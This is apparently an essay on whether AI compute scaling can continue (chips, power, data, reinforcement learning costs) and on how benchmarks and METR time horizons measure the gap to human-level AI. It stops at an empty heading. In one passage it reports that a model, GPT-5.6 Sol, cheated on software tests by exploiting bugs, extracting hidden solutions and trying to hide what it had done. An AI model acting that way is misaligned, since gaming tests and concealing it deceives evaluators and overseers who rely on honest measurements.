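Lloyd's limits apply to machines that nobody knows how to build. A company training a model next year needs chips that a factory is already making and electricity that a grid can already deliver, so it could run short of both while still far below those limits. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 3,000, and no chip factory or power grid expands that quickly.

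### The case that scaling is nearly over

In December 2025 Dettmers argued that this growth was about to end. A chip has to bring numbers together before it can combine them. By his account, arithmetic takes fewer resources as transistors shrink, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Processors keep the data they need most in small stores called caches. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one, but they are slower because they are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 FLOP/s on a single chip, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough to use that capacity.

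Dettmers also thinks that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added support for 16-bit numbers, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, faster memory, hardware that moves data in bulk, then support for 8-bit and finally 4-bit numbers. They can add each feature only once. Shorter numbers take less memory and computation, but engineers can halve the length of 4-bit numbers only twice before reaching a single bit. He expects better ways of linking chips together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

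Finally, he argues that linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step forward takes several times the resources of the one before. His example is particle physics, where experiments costing billions now mostly rule theories out. He thinks the same is true of ideas, because most new ones refine old ones and add little. Exponential improvement in GPUs used to offset the growing resources that AI progress needs. Now that this improvement has stopped, he says, developers have "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

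The claim that progress requires exponentially more resources fits the scaling laws, but it implies a slowdown rather than a halt. Suppose each step forward takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Developers would take one step a year if effective compute grew tenfold annually, but each step would take nearly six years if it grew 50% a year.

His view of ideas fits the record less well. Genewein and colleagues report that the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms has lasted for a decade. The gain comes mostly from many small changes, and over ten years it compounds to about 59,000-fold.

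### Fu's reply and the evidence from 2026

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he argued that developers leave most of their existing chips' capacity unused. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed, and inference often less than 10%. He also said that today's models lag behind what the newest hardware makes possible, because developers had trained them on older hardware and had yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

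Perfect software could therefore speed up such training runs by at most five times, and inference by more than ten. Some of that speedup is clearly achievable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, and figures in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* imply that the run used about 40% of the chips' maximum 16-bit speed. But a fivefold gain would cover only one year of growth at the recent rate, and developers could achieve it only once. Low utilisation may also partly support Dettmers, since idle circuits are often waiting for data.

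Dettmers and Fu debated the question in January 2026. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said AI agents could already help with low-level GPU programs, which he considered an especially hard test. If he is right, AI could speed up the work of making better use of chips. Dettmers had written that even a superintelligence would not improve chips or neural networks much. But Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have already found improvements to production chip circuits and faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks.

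Chips have continued to do more work since Dettmers wrote his essay. Their total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings. Each unit of arithmetic speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Better software, faster memory or better links between chips could each explain some of that. Fu was right that existing arithmetic capacity could be used much better, though Dettmers had also expected gains from the links between chips to last into 2026.

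The move to 4-bit numbers has helped too. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that Llama 3.1 405B trained 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and that peak inference speed tripled on the same hardware. Converting DeepSeek-R1 to 4-bit numbers lowered its scores on two knowledge and reasoning tests by one point each and raised its score on a mathematics test by two. These are the manufacturer's own results, and they involve the last feature on Dettmers's list. Nvidia has only recently begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, so there has been little time to see whether it brings another large gain.

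Dettmers's claim that the transformer, the design behind most leading language models, is close to physically optimal looks doubtful. The standard design relates every piece of text to every other piece, and the work this takes grows with the square of the text's length. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long four leading models took to begin answering as their input grew. The delay grew with the square of the length for two GPT-5.6 models, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed the design or organised the computing better, but either way there was room for a large improvement in handling long inputs.

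The clusters Fu was waiting for now exist too. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang said in September that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Huang also declared that the model was AGI, but his company sells the chips, and the size of a cluster doesn't show how capable the resulting model is.

### How much more efficient conventional chips could become

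An H100, a leading Nvidia chip in 2024, draws 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules. If each operation erased 5,000 bits, the theoretical minimum at room temperature, called the Landauer limit, would be about 1.4 × 10^−17 joules. The chip would therefore use about 50,000 times the minimum.

Most of that gap is probably out of reach for conventional chips. Cannell estimates that a reliable switch needs about fifty times the Landauer minimum, which would leave room for a thousandfold improvement. Epoch AI found that AI chips' speed per watt rose by about 28% a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement would take 28 years.

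Wires could end the improvement much sooner. If wires and their amplifiers use half of a chip's energy, which is within Markov's range, improving only the switches could never make the chip more than twice as efficient. Dettmers is therefore right to focus on moving data, but engineers can reduce the energy this takes by stacking memory closer to the processor or arranging the work so that data moves less often.

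### Power, chips and money up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computation used for training could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated how large a training run each resource would allow and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Resource | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
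|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for signals and calculations in sequence | Modern chip clusters | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

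A model divides text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The last row reflects the need to train in steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. A developer can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model little. Larger models therefore need more steps, and adding chips doesn't remove the wait.

Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again and that training would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023, which is enough in total, but getting 6 gigawatts to a few sites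 is difficult.

Two of those three savings would be hard to repeat. Developers can switch to 8-bit numbers only once, and training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and would reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, waiting for better chips and methods makes more sense than continuing an old run. If training compute grew fivefold a year after 2030 and chips became only 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power needed for one run would rise from 6 gigawatts to the average supply of the entire United States in 2023 in a little over three years. Growth almost certainly has to slow from its recent rate in the early 2030s unless efficiency improves much faster.

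Data centre construction has kept up well so far. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. North American AI data centres had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. xAI's Grok 4, launched in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from there, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029, ahead of Epoch's date.

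The worldwide supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI also reported that, in May 2026, demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

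Memory affects both how many chips manufacturers can finish and how much each chip can do. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and delivers data quickly. In 2024 Epoch named this memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor as the main constraints on chip supply. It expected factories to expand enough by 2030 for a training run of about 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a fiftyfold range around that estimate.

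For a while, the leading AI companies can expand their computing faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading developers probably used less than half, even counting the AI labs inside Google and Meta. If the three companies started at 25% and their computing grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years.

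Money may run short before chips do. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about ninety times the earlier rate. This fits Dettmers's point that progress now requires exponentially rising budgets. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can cover such a gap by borrowing or selling shares, but only while investors expect the revenue to follow.

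Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for clusters with more than 100,000 H100s, though xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, which is that large, in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. If a tenfold expansion takes two years instead of one, yearly growth falls from a factor of 10 to about 3.2.

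Local opposition could add delays. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that American construction for 2027 was largely secure, but that a long freeze on permits in Texas was the biggest risk for 2028. A general halt in construction therefore looks unlikely before Dettmers's two years end in December 2027. He could still be right that the extra computing will produce too little progress to justify its price.

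*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out a later and more plausible version of his concern. It argues that spending can't keep up its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in computation for pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning from text, would take until about 2050. Progress could then be slow for decades because of limited spending rather than any change in physical limits.

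### Running out of text

A larger model needs more examples to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that the largest useful training run grows roughly with the square of the available data, so a hundred times as much computation needs about ten times as much text. On that basis, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need around 700 trillion tokens. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch expected that to grow by only 50% by 2030.

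One run of that size would use roughly the whole indexed web, including its spam and repetition. Pictures, sound and video could triple the supply, and developers can train on good text several times. These measures might be enough for 2030, but they couldn't support tenfold increases for long.

Models can also produce their own training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of practice could overcome the shortage of text relatively smoothly. It needs no new web text, but it uses a lot of computation.

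### What reinforcement learning costs

During pre-training, a model learns from every token it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether its answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. On a test based on a difficult American mathematics competition, giving the model o1 100 times as much inference compute raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The next model, o3, fitted this pattern, as its score rose from about 26% to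 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord then estimated how much more compute it would take to match the improvement from one main GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each generation used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Earlier studies suggest that inference compute would have to rise about 1,000-fold to match this. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so its compute would have to rise about a millionfold.

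The early gains took little extra computation because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase might raise the total computation for training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. But judging by xAI's charts, Grok 4 used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, making it 5.5 times as large. Ord wrote in late 2025 that developers might get one or two more improvements this way with little extra computation. After that, most gains would have to come from longer thinking, which requires more computation every time someone uses the model.

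Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025, the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, the cost of using 1,000 times as much inference would fall to the original level in three to four years.

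Epoch also doubts the 10,000 figure, because Ord had to read it from a few points on charts with little detail. A newer training method improved more than twice as fast with extra computation as an older one, though only in much smaller experiments. If that held for the largest models, reinforcement learning would need about 100 times as much computation for the same gain, rather than 10,000 times. But small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on tests than in real work, which would make prices seem to fall faster than they do.

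Ord's wider point is stronger than his exact numbers. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he writes that all gains from using more computation depend on exponentially growing inputs and must therefore end. He adds that this growth may be hiding basic faults in the learning algorithms. If so, those faults will matter more once the growth slows.

### How long a millionfold increase would take

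Genewein and colleagues' three yearly growth factors (1.5 for chips, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms) show how much each shortage would matter. If g is the yearly growth factor, the number of years needed for a millionfold increase is

6 ÷ log₁₀ g

since a million is 10^6. For comparison, the three steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pre-training compute by about a million, before counting any gain from better algorithms.

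| What continues | Yearly growth | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips, higher spending and better algorithms | 11.25 | 6 |
| Better chips and algorithms, with level spending | 4.5 | 9 |
| Better algorithms alone | 3 | 13 |
| Better algorithms alone, at half that factor | 1.5 | 34 |

If spending stayed level, the increase would take only about three years longer. On these figures, even if Dettmers is right that chips will stop improving, it would take about thirteen years, provided that algorithms kept improving threefold a year. It would take decades only if algorithmic progress slowed as well.

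The first row may be slightly optimistic. Better chips and higher spending together should multiply the supply of computing by 3.75 a year, but Epoch's data on chip sales show it growing only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes seven years instead of six. The algorithm factor could be too high or too low. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of about sixfold a year for recent models, but these figures measure how much less computing developers need to repeat an earlier result, which doesn't necessarily make new abilities possible.

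A shortage of computing power could also slow the work on algorithms. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and some methods help only in large models. If spending stops growing, the threefold gain may shrink. But AI systems could speed up the work on algorithms by doing more of the research.

Growth will probably slow in stages. If all three factors continue for four more years, until the end of 2030, effective compute will have grown about 16,000-fold. If only algorithms improve after that, growth will reach a millionfold after about eight years in total at a threefold improvement a year, or fourteen at 50% a year. If the full rate lasts only two more years, the totals are about ten and twenty-four years. Two years is the longer of Dettmers's two estimates, but counted here from a year later.

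## Measuring the gap with benchmarks and task lengths

Growth in effective compute can help us estimate when AI might reach human level only if we also know how much ability today's models lack. Researchers usually measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark, so a percentage on its own can mean very little.

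### One model with two scores

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that produced the scores. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write as it played. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condensed the conversation when it grew long.

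| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher with its reasoning turned off than at full effort in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Astra's lower score in the Standard harness was mostly due to poor memory.

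The Standard harness is better for comparing models, because every developer's model plays under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people don't forget their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which is a large improvement. Many news stories instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but that isn't a proper comparison because the 99.9% came from a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that Sol did much better when it kept its reasoning. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's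 harness.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game, but that doesn't mean each person solved every one. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. Astra, running at maximum effort with the adapter, still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

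### What else a percentage can hide

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam covers specialist questions from many academic fields. Both have definite, checkable answers, but a typical adult would score close to zero on either, so neither test can measure how far a model is from the median person. A model could beat almost everyone on them and still fail at things most adults find easy, such as noticing that a request makes no sense.

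ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, suits the target better because its puzzles need little knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results on the older puzzles come from models that answer in one go, models that reason at length and competition programs with strict limits on computing. A ranking that mixes these groups reflects the computing allowed as much as ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, even without written reasoning ("no chain of thought", or no-CoT), Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than earlier models had.

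OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with about 75 for Sol, so the scores leave out much of the improvement. They also don't show how well a typical office worker would do.

Scoring rules can change the results even more. If a model has to write a report that meets ten requirements and always meets nine, it gets 90% on a test that gives partial credit and 0% on one that doesn't. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that this was a partial-credit score. The two models also ran at different effort settings, and Astra's score covered 122 tasks while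 Fable's covered 113.

Stricter scoring rules can make a fairly reliable model look poor. In a test of financial analysis from spreadsheets and reports, the same Astra model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%, because 0.91^5 is about 0.625.

Some problems are faulty. An impossible task keeps even a perfect model below 100%, while a badly written scoring program can mark a wrong answer as correct. Other problems leak into the training data, so a model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Test makers can reduce this risk by keeping problems private, but a developer can still train a model on very similar ones.

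### How METR measures the length of tasks

A percentage stops being informative once a model gets almost everything right. Time horizons avoid this in principle, because testers can always add longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled contractors attempt self-contained tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.
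2. Each model attempts every task six times. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.

The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to be a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

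The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Some short tasks contain a step the model can't do, and some long ones contain only steps it can do easily. If human time were a perfect guide, a model would pass every task shorter than its horizon and fail every longer one, and its 50% and 80% horizons would be the same. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

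*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On such a curve, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has an 80% horizon of one hour, a 90% horizon of 23 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than a minute and a half, although METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more very short tasks. The difference between the 50% and 80% horizons can be larger, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, which gives that model 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

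A 50% horizon may be enough for programming work where tests quickly catch bad answers and retrying is easy, but it is a poor guide to work where nobody notices errors until later.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve. METR thinks the contractors' times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the contractors start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but their lengths differ greatly between fields.

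The doublings also aren't equally difficult. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could produce several doublings.

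### Why the strongest models ran off the scale

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves. For Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the following month it called even the larger suite nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended.

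Only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements beyond that length were unreliable. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated. It exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable.

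*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes progress in the skills needed for AI research as fast and increasingly hard to measure. The new suite METR released in November has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

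Longer tasks alone can't solve this problem. A program can check whether code runs, but people have to decide whether a research idea is worth pursuing, and they may disagree.

### Comparing test results with real work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models did much worse on less structured tasks. Developers have since published figures from their own internal work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

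In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and broken tools. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

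The gap is probably real, but different measurement methods account for much of its size. METR's highest direct measurement at an 80% success rate by May 2026, 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, is only about twelve times Naam's figure for OpenAI. Naam also notes that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's times. If OpenAI's researchers estimated how long the tasks would take them, that could explain most of the twelvefold difference. But OpenAI had stronger models by October than METR had tested in May, so an up-to-date comparison would probably show a wider gap.

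The 80% standard also makes the OpenAI result sound worse than it is. The same agents completed nearly half the two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of about two hours. They can do some substantial research tasks but can't be relied on to finish short ones.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. That standard is a higher bar than human-level AI, but the result shows that a model can lead a broad index and still fall short on ordinary professional tasks.

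### A checklist of supposed barriers

*Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, compiled by the research group AI Impacts around 2019, lists published arguments that known methods would never produce human-level AI. It takes no position on how strong those arguments are. It also sets a high bar for human-level AI, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The list still shows which abilities researchers thought were missing before large language models became widespread.

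Common sense is among the hardest abilities to measure. On the no-chain-of-thought suite, Astra scored close to the maximum overall and did much better than earlier models at causal reasoning and the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. OpenAI also claimed that Astra was much better than earlier models at understanding users' intentions. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes its successor as solving extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's summary of users' reactions, not a controlled test, but it concerns the everyday understanding that short puzzles can miss.

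AI systems have become much better at answering open-ended questions, and they can now beat elite debaters at changing people's minds in political arguments. But persuading people is different from judging which answer is better, and in METR's new suite the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In the table, "met" means a leading model has shown the ability in a demanding test, and "partly met" means it has done so only in some settings.

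| Supposed barrier | By late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Innate knowledge that learning can't supply | Partly met | Astra masters games that assume only basic knowledge of the world (ARC Prize) |
| Need for too much data | Partly met | Astra learns new games in fewer actions than people, but only after enormous training (ARC Prize) |
| Causal models of the world | Partly met | Success in small worlds with fixed rules (ARC Prize) |
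| Compositionality, or combining known parts in new ways | Met | Astra builds long plans from symbols it has invented (ARC Prize) |
| Abstract symbolic rules | Met | Astra writes down how a game works as logical rules (ARC Prize) |
| Hierarchical structure, as in grammar | Met | Models complete programming tasks that take people hours and depend on nested code (METR) |
| Transfer of lessons between tasks | Partly met | Success still varies threefold between kinds of research work (OpenAI) |
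| Common sense | Partly met | Strong on short tests, but misreads users' wishes (thezvi) |
| Open-ended question answering | Partly met | Worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America) |
| Skilled handling of objects by robots | Outside the target | A physical skill, listed among the long-unsolved tasks (AI Impacts) |
| Past predictions of success were wrong | Unmet | No model tested met Epoch's employee standard (Hong) |
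| Other sciences took centuries | Unmet | Even Astra's near-perfect score does not make it AGI (ARC Prize) |

The last two items are arguments from history, and only the arrival of human-level AI would fully answer them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the comparison with other sciences. Physicists took 99 years to detect the gravitational waves that Einstein predicted, and Brooks expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years. Slow progress in other fields doesn't show that AI will be slow too, but benchmarks can't rule that out.

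Several of the more favourable marks depend on one set of games. Astra's notes on these games are good evidence that it can use symbols. In one game it recorded that it should extend one mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first. In a maze with guards, where it could run code, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting patrols. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a system that plays them well might still build poor causal models of a company or a disease.

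It is also unclear whether the list's original claims have turned out to be false. The list defines current methods as those involving "no qualitatively new ideas". Reinforcement learning was already known in 2019, but using it to make language models reason at length may or may not count as a new idea. Critics could therefore have been right about the systems they knew but wrong about how soon developers would improve them.

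### Why both sides can claim support

Some expectations have failed quickly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it expected people to remain more efficient than machines, which might need far more trial and error to solve a game. Within six months, Astra was using about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that models answering without written reasoning might exceed a horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes.

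The opposite mistake, treating success at one game as evidence of general intelligence, is older. Sublime (2024) recalls in *The AI Race* that Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining 200 million positions a second, a method that gave it no wider understanding. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar defeated leading players of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 200 years of practice. But at first it could play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it had trained on, whereas a human beginner can cope with a new map.

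Astra's success in unfamiliar games goes well beyond AlphaStar's, and Sublime's conclusion that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI looks weaker than it did in 2024. But the reasoning error he describes is still common. A person who excels at a difficult intellectual task can usually manage many easier ones. Tests designed for people rely on that pattern, which machines don't follow.

When a machine passes a test, that is therefore good evidence against the claim that machines can never do that task, but much weaker evidence that they can do everything else people can. A failed test supports the claim that machine learning still falls short today, but it doesn't support any particular date for human-level AI.

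### Signs that a score is misleading

A gap may be exaggerated if changing the harness closes it. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its harness, compared with an official 30.16%. This is a vendor's own claim, and the harness may solve part of the task for the model. If other testers can reproduce the result with a harness that contains no knowledge of the games, the lower score mostly reflected how the model was set up. A gap may also be exaggerated if typical people fail the same test under the same conditions, or if all-or-nothing scoring hides steady improvement.

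The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a graded measure that METR has tried, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested six models, all older than Astra, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed in this contest. The best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. If METR had only recorded whether each model reached a pass mark of, say, 5%, all six would have failed and the differences between them would not have shown.

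In the same trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 first seemed to have made progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. A success deserves suspicion if nobody has repeated it, if it depends on a handful of tasks or if the model's seller chose the comparison. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the best models, so solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Many of these tasks were cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems, which AI companies also train their models to do. Models could therefore improve on these tasks without improving as much at other work, and a horizon measured only on these tasks would not show the difference.

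## Measuring the gap in learning, physical work and whole jobs

A benchmark task usually lasts minutes or hours, and the model starts with no history. Most jobs draw on experience built up over a much longer time. An accountant in her third year at a firm knows which clients pay late and which figures to distrust, and she learned this on the job from a handful of cases. A model could do well on every short test and still be unable to learn a job that way.

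### How much experience people and models need

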